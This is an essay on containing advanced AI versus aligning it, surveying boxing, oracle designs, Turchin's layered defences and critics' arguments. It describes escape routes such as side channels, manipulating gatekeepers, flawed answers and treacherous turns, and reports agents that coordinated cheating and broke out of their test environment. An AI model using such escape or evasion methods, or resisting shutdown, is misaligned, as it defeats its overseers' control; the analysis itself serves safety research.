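# Containing advanced AI and drawing useful information from it

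## What containment is and how it differs from alignment

Containment is a way of using an artificial intelligence without trusting it. People restrict how the system can affect the world and take only its answers. For example, a laboratory might have a system that is far better at science than any person. The staff do not know its goals and have some reason to worry about them, but they want it to design a drug for a disease nobody can treat and prove a theorem nobody has proved. They could spend years trying to give the system goals they would be happy to see it pursue, or they could put it in a room with no network connection, pass in a question and read the answer.

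Containment, also called boxing or confinement, means restricting how a system can affect the world, whatever its goals are. The restrictions can be physical, such as the walls of a locked room; software, such as a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program runs; or procedural, such as a rule that two people must read each answer before anyone acts on it. Ambitious alignment instead means giving a system goals good enough that it would be safe even when powerful and unconfined. A system is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its developers intend, even if it has no malice. For example, if the developers wanted true answers and the system's only goal is to give answers that get high marks, it is misaligned.

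An oracle is an AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes oracles as not particularly safe but still "strictly safer than general AIs". The comparison is easy to accept because a general AI can also talk to people and do much else. It is harder to say how safe an oracle is in absolute terms.

### The two strategies side by side

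*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), a survey of whether people can control advanced AI at all, draws a distinction that matches the one between containment and alignment. Capability control limits the harm a system can do, while motivational control tries to build a system that would not want to do harm even without those limits.

Containment aims to establish that a system can reach the world only through routes people have approved, and that nothing harmful travels along them. Ambitious alignment aims to establish what the system itself would do if nothing stopped it. Much of containment's appeal is that engineers know how to examine a system's surroundings, such as a cable, a wall or a list of permitted outputs, but have no comparable way to examine its goals, particularly if it was produced by training. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in *The singularity* (2010)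 that designers of a system that learns don't directly control its final state, only where it starts, how it learns and what earns it a reward.

Every time they ask a question, the staff who contain their system have to close every route out, withhold information that the system could use against them, and judge the drug design without being fooled. The staff who align their system have to choose goals that stay good when it acts on a scale nobody can supervise, get those goals into the system, and make sure they persist when it changes or builds a successor. Goals that are almost right are not enough. In Chalmers's example, people could not expect to survive in the long run if a system valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence.

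Containment and alignment also differ in what happens when they partly fail. If one layer of a container has a bug, another may catch the problem, which is why *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) recommends combining several dissimilar mechanisms with intrusion detection. But if every layer fails, the laboratory has released a system whose goals nobody has improved. If alignment partly fails, an unconfined system pursues slightly wrong goals with its full power. The error may also go unnoticed for a while, because a system with the wrong goals has a reason to behave well as long as people are checking.

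This is why people who put their hopes in alignment also build containers. Babcock and colleagues regard containment as a tool for testing and developing systems, not as a long-term solution. They think an AI would not need a container if it had learned human values and was also corrigible, meaning that it helped its creators find and fix its bugs or at least did not resist them. But they think developers are very unlikely to get this right the first time. Their earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), starts from the same worry, that prudent teams will test a system heavily before using it, but testing a system at or above human level may itself be dangerous. Containment for testing is meant to end once the system passes, though a system that fails stays in. The laboratory with the drug and the theorem instead plans to benefit from the system without ever letting it out.

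A contained system can provide designs, proofs, forecasts and explanations, but people have to carry out whatever its answers call for. If it designs a drug, somebody must synthesize the molecule and run the trials. A proof is easier to use, because a proof checker, a program such as Lean that verifies every step of a formally written proof, can confirm it without anyone trusting its author. The checker needs a specification, a precise statement of what a proof, program or design must satisfy, and nobody can write one for "cures the disease and does no other harm". An aligned system could run the trials itself, or defend a computer network in the seconds that an attack takes. Chalmers thought many of the gains from advanced AI might lie in that kind of direct access, which a contained system never gets.

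### Why goals matter in a system that only answers

The usual argument that an oracle's goals matter, even though it cannot act directly on the world, starts with instrumental goals, which are worth having because they help with almost any other aim. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed several: protecting oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving oneself and acquiring resources. Omohundro called these "basic AI drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone specifically counteracts them.

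Suppose training has left the laboratory's oracle with the goal of having its answers marked correct, now and in future. More computing power would give it better answers. Influence over the questions would give it easier ones. If the staff switch it off there are no more marks, so it has a reason to avoid that, and control of the marking would be best of all. Nothing in this chain requires hostility to anyone. Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, drew a similar conclusion in the book *Human Compatible* (2019): an oracle would have an incentive to escape so as to gain computing resources and perhaps control what people ask it. An older version comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, who imagined a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis that takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. (An AI-assisted proof arrived in November 2026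 and nothing of the kind happened, but Minsky's point was about what an unlimited goal would make worthwhile, and he was not forecasting how the proof would come.)

An oracle can act on such incentives by finding a hole in its confinement or through the answers it gives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the second possibility, that an oracle's answers could subtly steer people toward its own ends. For example, the drug might work exactly as promised, but the oracle could add a reasonable-sounding note that the next drug will need a larger computer and a live connection to a medical database.

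The argument applies only if the system has goals that reach past the present answer and can plan for them. Chalmers accepted that people might build a question-answerer with no goals of its own, but doubted that such systems would remain the only kind for long. Instrumental behaviour has also appeared in practice. In August 2026 researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what more than 1,200 OpenAI agents had done on a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI had mistakenly given them tasks with no legitimate solution. The agents started a message board to coordinate cheating, and hundreds of them broke out of their environment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that they had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, often on the grounds that it was generally useful. The episode is weak evidence about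 how often a pure question-answerer would behave this way, because these agents had tools and days to use them. It is much better evidence that the tendency can appear without anyone writing it into the task.

Containment does not require knowing whether the theory of AI drives is true. Babcock and colleagues remark that even if the theory is false, it still gives an upper bound on how difficult containment is. A container that can hold a system determined to escape will also hold one that is indifferent to escaping.

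### Barrier, inputs and answers

A container has three things to manage, and a design that does well on one can do badly on the others.

The most familiar part of containment is the barrier, which has to stop the system from acting on anything outside through an unapproved route. Some of these routes are side channels, which are unintended paths for information such as timing, heat or radio emissions. Disconnecting the machine from the internet, which engineers call an air gap, gives only limited protection. Babcock and colleagues explain that an air gap does not protect the monitoring equipment, the integrity of the tests or the hardware, because these are all on the system's side of the gap.

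Containment also concerns the information that goes into a system. A system that knows a lot about people can manipulate them more easily, and Chalmers concluded that a sealed system must be sealed in both directions. On this view, its makers should not talk to it or let it read human texts, and they should minimize design quirks that might reveal who built its world. Present-day language models fail that condition before they are contained, because they learn from enormous quantities of human writing. Questions also give the system information. To ask for a drug, the laboratory has to describe the disease and the chemistry it can perform, and the less it says, the worse the answer is likely to be.

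Answers leave the containment through an output channel, which is defined by who or what receives them and how many bits can pass. The receiver may be a proof checker or a gatekeeper, the person who reads a contained system's answers and could loosen its confinement. A channel of *k* bits can deliver any one of 2^*k* different messages. A yes or no takes one bit, and picking one molecule from a list of 1,000 takes about ten, since 2^10 is 1,024. A page of free text can carry thousands of bits, which leaves room for an argument, a plea or a piece of working code. The laboratory could manage with less than a page, because the structure of a small molecule fits into perhaps a few hundred bits. The explanation takes up the rest, and the staff could do without it if they are willing to test a molecule without knowing the reasons for choosing it.

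A perfect barrier gives no protection against a persuasive answer, and a one-bit channel gives none against a flaw in the hardware.

### The idea up to 2012

The problem is older than the worry about AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. He described obvious leaks, such as writing the data to a file, and less obvious ones. The program could encode a message in the bill it sends for its services, or open and close files in a pattern that another program watches. It could also vary how hard it works the computer, so that a cooperating program running at the same time can read the message from changes in the machine's performance. Even if this effect is tiny, a suitable code can use it to send information reliably, though slowly.

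Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all of this. Lampson judged that rule "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. The workable alternatives were to let the customer dictate everything the program feeds into such channels or, more easily, to limit the channels' capacity and accept a little leakage. In his essay *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy later traced AI confinement to Lampson's paper and gave a similar example, in which an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan could use it to send Morse code.

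Lampson's problem differs from AI containment in two ways. His leaks need somebody outside who is waiting for the message, while an AI may have no accomplice until it recruits one. Lampson also set aside a second danger, that the program "may not perform as advertised", as having no general technical solution short of certifying the program. That danger is close to the centre of the AI problem. Lampson's customer can at least show the wrong output as evidence, but the laboratory with its drug design may not recognise a bad answer, because one from a system better than its staff at science may look like a good one.

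Work on nanotechnology extended containment from preventing data leaks to holding dangerous contents. In *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler (1986) proposed "sealed assembler laboratories" for work on molecular machines that could copy themselves. Each laboratory would be the size of a thumb. Inside, layers of sensors and a diamond shell would surround a work space no wider than a human hair, with a charge that would burn the contents if anything broke through. The design would "let out information, but not dangerous replicators", and after a public safety review, people could build the laboratory's inventions. This is almost the whole contain-and-extract strategy, applied to machines without minds. Drexler expected simple replicators to be easy to contain because they would be neither intelligent nor designed to escape. For AI, the book relies on other methods, including redundancy, diverse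 designs and machines that check one another.

The claim that Drexler also wanted to confine AI comes from *Technological Singularity*, an essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March of that year. In a passage quoted at some length in *satchlj's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vinge says Drexler held that people could confine superhuman devices and use their results safely. Vinge disagreed, calling confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's time, he argues, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to bring about release. At that ratio, a gatekeeper who spends half a minute on an answer gives the system about a year to prepare the next one. The argument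 assumes that the prisoner may give any kind of advice, so it is weaker when the prisoner may only pick from a list.

Eliezer Yudkowsky tested the point on people in role-played experiments in the early 2000s, and Chalmers later brought it to philosophers. He spoke at the Singularity Summit in October 2009 (David Wood, *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, 2009) and published his paper in 2010. Chalmers proposed creating early AI systems inside simulated worlds from which nothing could leak, watching how they behaved, and widening their access in stages if they proved benign. He concedes in the paper that a perfectly leakproof system would be impossible or at least pointless, and that a superintelligence would almost certainly escape if it wanted to. He still recommends the method for the early stages because it is almost certainly safer than giving the systems bodies.

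Chalmers saw the sealed world mainly as a place to inspect a system before deciding whether to let it out. Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) gave the idea its name in computer science, the AI confinement problem, and aimed to draw benefits from a superintelligence while it was still confined. According to Babcock and colleagues, the paper sorted levels of communication by how much information they share, introduced the notion of "safe questions" and proposed a protocol meant to keep hidden messages out of the answers. Yampolskiy claimed only that the protocol "might delay" the harm. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published their analysis of how to control and use an oracle in the same year.

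## The case for containing first and asking questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom turned to oracles because making a superintelligence safe in general had proved "considerably harder than expected". In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), they reviewed ways to control an oracle and concluded only that it "might be safer than unrestricted AI". In a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong called the exercise "generally discouraging" but still recommended steering research on highly intelligent AI towards oracles.

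### Precautions and how much they help

Armstrong loosely grouped precautions into capability control, motivational control, and checks and balances (ways to catch an oracle that misbehaves). Yampolskiy's survey also uses the first two terms.

Physical capability control is the part that engineers understand best. Armstrong imagined a metal cage that blocks radio signals, with explosives around it and a concrete bunker over the top. The oracle would have no robot arms and little or no control over anything with moving parts. He preferred simple barriers to sophisticated ones, because an oracle might conceivably hack an advanced lock with a blinking light but could not break down a wall without limbs. He thought every oracle should have such precautions, but that they are not enough to make one safe.

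The next step is to control information, and the most useful way is to narrow the output. If the laboratory's oracle may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries less than two bits, and the oracle needs far longer to persuade anyone of anything. But a thousand such answers add up to nearly 1,600 bits, and even a truthful "yes" can push research in a direction that suits the oracle. Resetting the oracle after each run disrupts some long-term plans. Running it inside several layers of simulated computer helps if it is a technical system that gets technical questions. Restricting the input ranks last. Chalmers had thought this essential. Armstrong agreed that a question can reveal a great deal, but argued that people cannot measure how much it reveals to a mind that draws better inferences than they do.

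One of Armstrong's checks is to test a random sample of the oracle's answers. Suppose the laboratory asks only questions that its staff could eventually answer themselves, and exhaustively checks 1,000 answers, picked at random after the oracle has given them. If all 1,000 are sound, the staff can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand are bad. They learn much less about questions beyond their own ability, which are the ones they built the oracle to answer. They could also ask several very different oracles the same question and prevent them from communicating, so that a lie works only if all of them tell the same one. Armstrong had less faith in setting out temptations, such as extra computing resources, to see whether the oracle takes them. This may expose a system early in its development, but a system cleverer than its testers would ignore the temptations.

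Armstrong expected research on motivational control to be the most productive, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to contain an AI without shaping its goals. A rule such as "stay in the box" must define the oracle (including copies and near-copies), the box, and what counts as staying in. For example, it must allow waste heat to leave but not a laser beam. Training with rewards can teach a system concepts that nobody knows how to define, but people cannot easily check what it has learned, and the training also teaches it to study whoever gives the rewards. An explicit formula for what the system should value would be easier to check but much harder to write.

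An oracle calls for this much caution because people read its answers and may act on them. Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI in conversation, persuaded three of five gatekeepers to release him. Armstrong expected a real oracle to be far better at this, since it could look for each person's weaknesses and offer a world without poverty or disease. It could also provide brilliant technology with a hidden flaw. Even if it did nothing wrong, it could become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to switch it off.

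### The argument and its premises

The case for containing first rests on roughly four premises:

1. More kinds of system are safe to use as oracles than are safe to set loose.
2. People can say what a safe oracle should do without a theory of human values.
3. A safe oracle's answers would be worth having, and could help with alignment itself.
4. Developers can improve a container step by step, and each improvement counts.

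If all of these hold, a developer who cannot yet align a powerful system but is going to build one anyway should contain it and ask it questions.

A similar ordering appears in Mustafa Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), which announced a new superintelligence team at Microsoft. Under the heading "Containment is necessary", he asked how people could contain a system that keeps getting smarter than they are, "let alone align" it. He used containment broadly to mean securing and controlling a system, so the personal companions he wanted to build would not be isolated. He also thought that people would have to work on both containment and alignment constantly.

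**More kinds of system are safe as oracles than at large.** *An AI-in-a-box success model*, an essay posted on LessWrong in April 2022 in reply to people who thought alignment was doomed, opens with this claim. A system that would be safe at large would also be safe answering questions, while some systems would be safe only in the restricted role. But a wider range of safe systems doesn't always make training more likely to produce one, and the essay offers intuitions about that likelihood but no measurements.

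The writer puts most hope in two kinds of system. A myopic system cares only about its reward for the current question, so it gains nothing from persuading the staff of something that would help it next month. A "reversely aligned" system need not be friendly, but it would much rather its operators stayed in power than another AI took over, so it would have a reason to give good advice about preventing a takeover. It also would not run large risks to seize power for itself. It might still manipulate people when it had little to lose by doing so, so it would need a strict container. The writer admits to having little idea what property to train for to get such a system, and a reader replied that nobody knew how to verify or enforce myopia either.

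People would make the long-term plan themselves and ask the myopic oracle only for parts that they can test quickly and that involve no irreversible step. For example, they could ask for a simple program that predicts short-term share prices, and reward the oracle only after the program has made money. The writer, whose background is in high-frequency trading, notes that one day can be long enough for a test. If 550 of a day's 1,000 trades make a profit, that is strong evidence, because 1,000 tosses of a fair coin would give 550 or more heads less than once in a thousand tries. (The illustration goes on to spend the profits on a giant surveillance agency and on bribing other AI researchers to stop. The writer cheerfully calls the plan lame.)

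The essay lists three risks: persuasion, technical escape, and plans that look good but have subtle flaws that benefit the AI. It describes the last as the most devastating. Testing whether a program makes money today does not rule out such flaws, because the same program could do something else in a year, when it is running on thousands of machines outside the box.

**A safe oracle needs no theory of human values.** Libertarians, communists, utilitarians and religious groups would each build different values into an AI that acts on its own, but Armstrong thought they would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. In his words, "the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant for safe OAI" (oracle AI). His rough supporting argument was that a full description of any of these groups' values would be enormously long, so a safe general AI should be many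 orders of magnitude harder to specify than a safe oracle. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper on what people can expect from AI agents, gives two related reasons to doubt alignment. Values are extremely hard to define consistently across all situations and cultures, and there is no unique set of values to align a system with.

However, a goal with a short description may be just as hard to instil as one with a long description. Armstrong wrote that designing provably safe goals "is not much simpler" for an oracle, and that anyone who managed it could probably build a safe general AI instead. So most of the reduction in difficulty has to come from the container, which is there to make up for imperfect goals. It is also uncomfortable that an oracle equally safe for Hitler and Gandhi will answer Hitler's questions too. Finally, a good answer takes more than accuracy, because the laboratory's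 oracle has to choose which facts about the drug to mention, and people who worry about different risks will want to hear different ones.

**A contained system could help with alignment.** The staff could ask it for better methods of examining an AI's goals. They could also study the system itself by testing it, retraining it when it fails and learning from each round. But every test gives the system a chance to influence the staff, for example when a researcher reads its answers to judge whether it is honest.

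One way to manage this is to estimate how much the staff would learn, and how much they would risk, for each bit of information a test lets out. An automated test that reports a whole-number percentage passes at most seven bits, since 2^7 is 128. A transcript long enough for a person to judge the system's character may pass tens of thousands. The staff would run the narrow tests first, retrain or shelve the system if it fails, and open a wider channel only when the knowledge they expect is worth the risk. By this reasoning, adding another researcher or another tool for looking inside the network may make a project with a very capable system less safe. Bits are a crude measure, since a reader with plenty of time is harder to fool than a hurried one, and both the benefit and the risk are hard to estimate in advance. The plan also assumes that nobody forces a release date. If managers or competitors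 do, the laboratory may have to deploy a system that is still misaligned.

### Turchin's four levels and the limit on uses

Alexey Turchin's *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021) is the most detailed attempt to show how improvements to a container add up. A treacherous turn is Bostrom's term for the moment when a system that has been cooperating turns against its owners. Turchin borrowed four levels of defence from nuclear power plants, where engineers try to keep a chain reaction steady and useful.

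| Level | In a nuclear plant | In an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Fuel with too little enriched uranium for a nuclear explosion | Goals and architecture that make the system halt or report an error when it fails |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Detectors that trigger emergency rods when neutrons increase | Alarms for attempts to read its own code or hide its reasoning, with automatic shutdown |
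| Barrier | A concrete building around the reactor | Isolation from the internet and a narrow output channel |
| Outside measures | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Ways to stop an escaped system, such as a hidden off switch that certain data would trigger |

Turchin gave boxing in the narrow sense, meaning the barrier alone, about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI. He put more weight on monitoring. A system has to form the idea of hiding its thoughts before it can hide them, so an observer could in principle see that idea before it is hidden. Turchin warned that the idea might be visible for only a millisecond, and that the method needs a system whose reasoning people can read, which ruled out most neural networks of the time. A system that is not yet superintelligent also has trouble improving itself in secret. For example, building a model of itself would more than double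 the computing power it uses, which staff could notice.

If four layers each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all four fail together one time in 10,000 (0.1^4). Even weak measures are worth having if they fail independently. Turchin listed around 30 measures, and if each fails 90% of the time, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^30, or about 4%.

Since no container has a failure chance of zero, Turchin's main practical conclusion was that people should use a fully general AI only a limited number of times. A self-driving car has to be safe at every moment over billions of seconds of driving. A laboratory may need only 1,000 answers from its oracle. Suppose that each use has an independent chance *p* of ending in catastrophe. The chance of getting through one use is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. In Turchin's example *p* is 1 in 10,000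 and *n* is 1,000, so the chance of no catastrophe is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. Other values work out as follows:

| Number of uses | *p* = 1 in 1,000 | *p* = 1 in 10,000 | *p* = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 36.8% | 90.5% |

When the total risk is small, it is roughly *n* times *p*, so asking a tenth as many questions reduces the risk as much as making the container ten times more reliable. A 10% chance of catastrophe is still enormous if the catastrophe could be human extinction. To bring the risk down to 1% at Turchin's failure rate, the laboratory would have to stop after about 100 questions.

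The limit also affects what people should ask for. Turchin suggested having the oracle write a narrow program that searches for life-extending drugs, so that people run the oracle only once. But elsewhere in the same paper he advised against using a contained AI as a programmer, because an AI would almost certainly need to write code to improve itself. This conflict is hard to avoid, because a program that replaces a thousand questions passes far more bits than a "yes" or "no" and then runs outside the container.

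### When failures are not independent

Turchin's figures assume that failures are independent across layers and across uses. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a single weakness opens all four layers, such as a persuadable administrator who holds every key. Then the chance of total failure is at least 1 in 100, however reliable each layer is separately. Turchin discussed this kind of objection and associated it with Yudkowsky. A sufficiently capable agent may be able to get through every layer or find a route that bypasses them all. Reactor containment is easier to design because it does not have to hold an intelligent adversary. Babcock and colleagues recommend dissimilar layers in their engineering guidelines, which reduces the problem but cannot remove a weakness that nobody has thought of.

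If failures are linked from one use to the next, a limit on uses may achieve nothing. Suppose the 1 in 10,000 is really the chance that this particular system can defeat the container whenever it tries, and that it will try at once. All of the risk then falls on the first question, so stopping after 100 questions instead of 1,000 doesn't reduce it. A patient system could be worse, because it might behave well for 999 questions and act on the one that matters, perhaps a request for code that will run on a hospital network. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the next answer will be safe.

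An AI's abilities can also grow between uses. The formula then becomes (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)...(1 − *p*ₙ). Suppose the laboratory installs a stronger model after every 250 questions, and each model has twice the failure chance of the one before. If the first has a failure chance of 1 in 10,000 per use, the chance of getting through 1,000 questions without a failure is about 69%, compared with about 90% if the laboratory had kept the first model. Turchin worried that owners with an elaborate containment system would feel safe enough to run more dangerous experiments. In that case, a better container lowers *p* at first, but the owners' confidence then raises both *n* and *p*.

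Doubling may also be too mild an assumption. Turchin thought that an oracle with an IQ of 100 could run a billion times without being able to take over the world, while one with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once. He made what he called an intuitive guess that people could safely operate a system equal to about ten humans working together, and that one equal to more than a thousand would break most of the defences. If danger rises that steeply, counting uses matters only for systems between those extremes, because a laboratory could question a weaker system without limit and not risk a takeover, but could not safely question a stronger one even once.

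Developers can slow the growth with two measures from Turchin's list, fixing the trained network in hardware and wiping its memory between tasks. These measures work on one model at a time, so they do not help when the laboratory replaces that model with a stronger one, and nobody knows how capable a model must be to become dangerous. Turchin therefore recommended his levels for systems around human ability, mainly to stop them from becoming superintelligent, and did not expect them to hold a system that was already superintelligent.

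## The case that containment cannot replace alignment

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom had already drawn a broader conclusion than Turchin's. He thought a physical box was easy to build, would work with many kinds of AI, and was unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. But he wanted developers to treat it as an extra precaution, and he called capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". Unless people plan to keep a superintelligence confined forever, he argued, they will have to learn how to give it good goals.

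Critics of containment offer four main arguments that it cannot replace alignment. They often treat these as a single argument, but the four depend on different assumptions about how capable the system is. Some parts apply only to a system far more capable than any person, while others already apply to one slightly more capable than the staff who question it.

### An answer that people act on is an action

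The laboratory asks for a drug design because it intends to make the drug. If the staff do whatever the oracle's design calls for, the oracle has chosen what they do. Locking the oracle in a room changes how it affects the world but does not stop it from doing so.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. Its owners hope to get miraculous technology through her, so she has to do many things she doesn't fully understand. The AI then has arms and legs, they write, and "it's just that we call those arms and legs 'Alice.'" The argument doesn't depend on the AI persuading Alice to let it out, though Yudkowsky and Soares think it probably could. Even if Alice were incorruptible and never loosened a restriction,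 she would still be carrying out steps whose results the AI understands better than she does.

Bostrom made a related point by comparing an oracle with a "genie", a system that carries out commands. People could ask an oracle for the easiest way to get something done, and it could reply with step-by-step instructions or even the source code of a genie. So an oracle and a genie make much the same things possible, but people can take different precautions with each.

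Yudkowsky gave an example in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, which is now published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. In it, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to firms that turn them into proteins. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker, and the mixture builds machinery that the AI can use. A contained oracle has no email account, but the laboratory using it is already willing to carry out its instructions.

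The best reply is that acting through people is different from acting directly, because people can read a design before they build anything. They can also build one piece of it, wait, ask another chemist or decide not to go ahead. Bostrom considered letting a confined genie build things itself and thought the extra speed was hardly worth giving up the stronger box available for an oracle. Alice can also check some answers before she acts on them. If she asks for a way through a maze, she can trace the route on the map first. An answer gives the system control over its reader only to the extent that she follows it without understanding what it will do.

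This argument applies even to an AI of limited ability. A dishonest financial adviser already acts on the world through clients, and an AI slightly better at chemistry than the laboratory's staff could act through them in the same way. Greater ability affects how much harm the system can do before anybody notices. The argument shows that containment is not enough on its own, but containment still helps, because a system that can act only through suspicious readers has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can also act by other means.

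### People cannot list the strategies of an abler mind

People building a container can only close the ways out that they think of, and a much more capable system will consider others. Bostrom's example is a machine with no arms, which might still be able to affect things outside its room by transmitting radio waves. It would do this just by running certain computations, since these move electrons around its circuits. Armstrong's metal cage would solve that problem, but Bostrom worried about how many similar problems nobody has noticed yet.

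Yudkowsky's version also covers routes that people can see but not understand. Thirteenth-century engineers given correct plans for an air conditioner still would not know why cold air comes out, because it relies on physical laws they had not discovered. He thinks people understand their own minds similarly poorly. Optical illusions and hypnosis show that the brain has regularities people did not expect, so a message could persuade a gatekeeper for reasons the gatekeeper would not understand even afterwards.

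The claim about much abler minds is hard to test, but a weaker version is enough to cause trouble. Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 candidate molecules that have passed every safety test, and one of them causes organ damage ten years later. If the staff pick at random, the chance of choosing the harmful one is 0.1%. If the oracle picks, knows which one is harmful and wants to do harm, the chance is 100%. The tests were good enough to guard against honest mistakes and bad luck, but not against an adversary that gets to choose. To do this, the oracle only has to know one fact about toxicology that the staff don't, which doesn't require superintelligence.

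Yudkowsky argues in his list that people can foresee every effect of an AI's plan only if the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain. They could not be sure of foreseeing every effect of a plan even from a hostile person who was only as clever as they were.

Yampolskiy goes further and deliberately studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. This is normal practice in computer security, but a defence that fails against such a system may still contain one that is only slightly more capable than the staff guarding it. He leaves these easier cases to future work, though he mentions that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses.

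His claim that a superintelligence is uncontainable is also narrower than it sounds. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey he co-wrote, defines uncontainability as the inability to prevent a superintelligence from harming people, if it chooses to, by recognising its intent in advance. Computability theory supports this claim by showing that no program can correctly judge, for every possible program, whether it is harmful. This is a problem for containment that depends on working out what the AI is planning. Physical barriers do not depend on that, and neither does a rule that the oracle may only pick from ten answers that people have already approved.

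This suggests the best reply, which is that people may be able to limit a system's options without listing its strategies. In the essay *Option control*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an agent's options as the product of its capabilities and its environment, so people can remove options by changing either one. Yudkowsky concedes that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at noughts and crosses. The game has so few possible moves that a careful player can check them all and always force at least a draw, without having to imagine every clever plan an opponent might have.

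Almost nothing about a real container is simple, because the computer is a physical object with billions of parts and the gatekeeper is a human being. Yudkowsky concludes that boxing can work only on "relatively weak AGIs" (artificial general intelligences, which can do most of the intellectual work that people do). People can simplify the permitted exchange, for example by accepting only a number from one to ten, but they still have to trust that the hardware sends nothing else and that they chose the ten options well.

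Some of Yudkowsky's objections apply only to very advanced systems. Armstrong suggested asking several isolated oracles the same question. Bostrom argued that this might work because there are many possible lies but only one truth, so oracles that cannot communicate may find the truth easiest to agree on. Yudkowsky replies that very advanced systems could cooperate without exchanging messages, by reasoning about each other's code. One could commit to sharing its gains with any other that approves its design, and the other could verify the commitment. He says human-level intelligences could not do this, so his objection gives no reason to avoid cross-checking systems that are slightly better than people.

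### A safe channel may be too narrow to be useful

Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete and never approached would be "safe, but useless". Chalmers likewise called a leakproof system impossible or pointless, because it has to affect people to be useful, and as soon as they observe it, some information has leaked out. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) also describes complete isolation as giving up the enormous benefits that superintelligence might bring.

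Watching an AI without asking it questions does not avoid the problem. Bostrom pointed out that an AI that expects to be watched could choose its behaviour to influence the people watching. It could even break down in whatever way would make them most likely to switch it on again.

Taken literally, this argument concerns only the extremes, where an AI has no effect on the world and poses no risk, or has unlimited effect and poses great risk. It doesn't follow that the risk outweighs the benefit at every level in between. Most medicines carry some risk at any dose that works, and doctors still prescribe them. To rule out the intermediate levels, critics need to show that an AI's answers become dangerous before they become useful enough.

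Yudkowsky argues that the first group with a very powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, because otherwise somebody less careful will soon do so. He calls this a "pivotal" use. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train most AI systems, though he says that he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be. He argues that if people already knew how to do the pivotal thing, they could do it today without the AI. Otherwise, the AI's plan must rely on facts that they lack, so they can't check whether it is safe. He concludes that people can't check any answer powerful enough to save the world.

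The second half of the dilemma assumes that people who could not have found a plan cannot check it either. That is often false. Bostrom recommended asking an untrustworthy oracle exactly those questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as a request for a mathematical proof. He also suggested showing it a supposedly safe AI design and asking it to explain any serious flaw in twenty words or less. The staff could then look for the flaw themselves. (He warned against asking many such questions, because every answer gives the oracle another chance to work on its readers.)

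Drug discovery gives a rough idea of how useful a narrow channel could be. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 molecules works and that all of them are safe enough to test. Testing them in random order takes about 500 trials on average. An honest oracle can identify the right one in ten bits, so the staff need only one trial. If the oracle lies, they waste one trial. The potential benefit far outweighs that loss, but this depends mostly on the assumption that every molecule is safe enough to test, and a molecule with a flaw that appears only after ten years would pass the same safety screening.

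Using a contained AI to design a good drug or prove a theorem does not stop a rival from building a dangerous AI. Critics of an oracle that outputs only formal proofs can ask which theorem would make the world safe. How severe the trade-off between safety and usefulness is depends on what people want from the AI. A channel of a few bits may be very useful to someone who wants medicines, but someone who wants to prevent every other laboratory from making a fatal mistake needs much more from it, and nobody has named a short answer that would achieve this.

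The critics' case is also weaker for less able systems. A page of text from an AI slightly better than its readers is less dangerous than a page from a superintelligence, so people could reasonably give it a wider channel. But the systems that need the narrowest channels are also the ones whose unrestricted answers would be most valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to choose usefulness over containment. The supplement's answer to whether developers could just keep the AI in a box is "They won't", on the grounds that laboratories already connect their systems to the internet and profit from doing so. This prediction about developers could be right even if boxes worked very well.

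### The system's goals stay as they were

Containing an AI does not improve its goals. After ten years of perfect confinement, a system could still have exactly the goals it started with, and by then its owners may depend on it. If they release it or it escapes, they still have to align it, with less time to do so.

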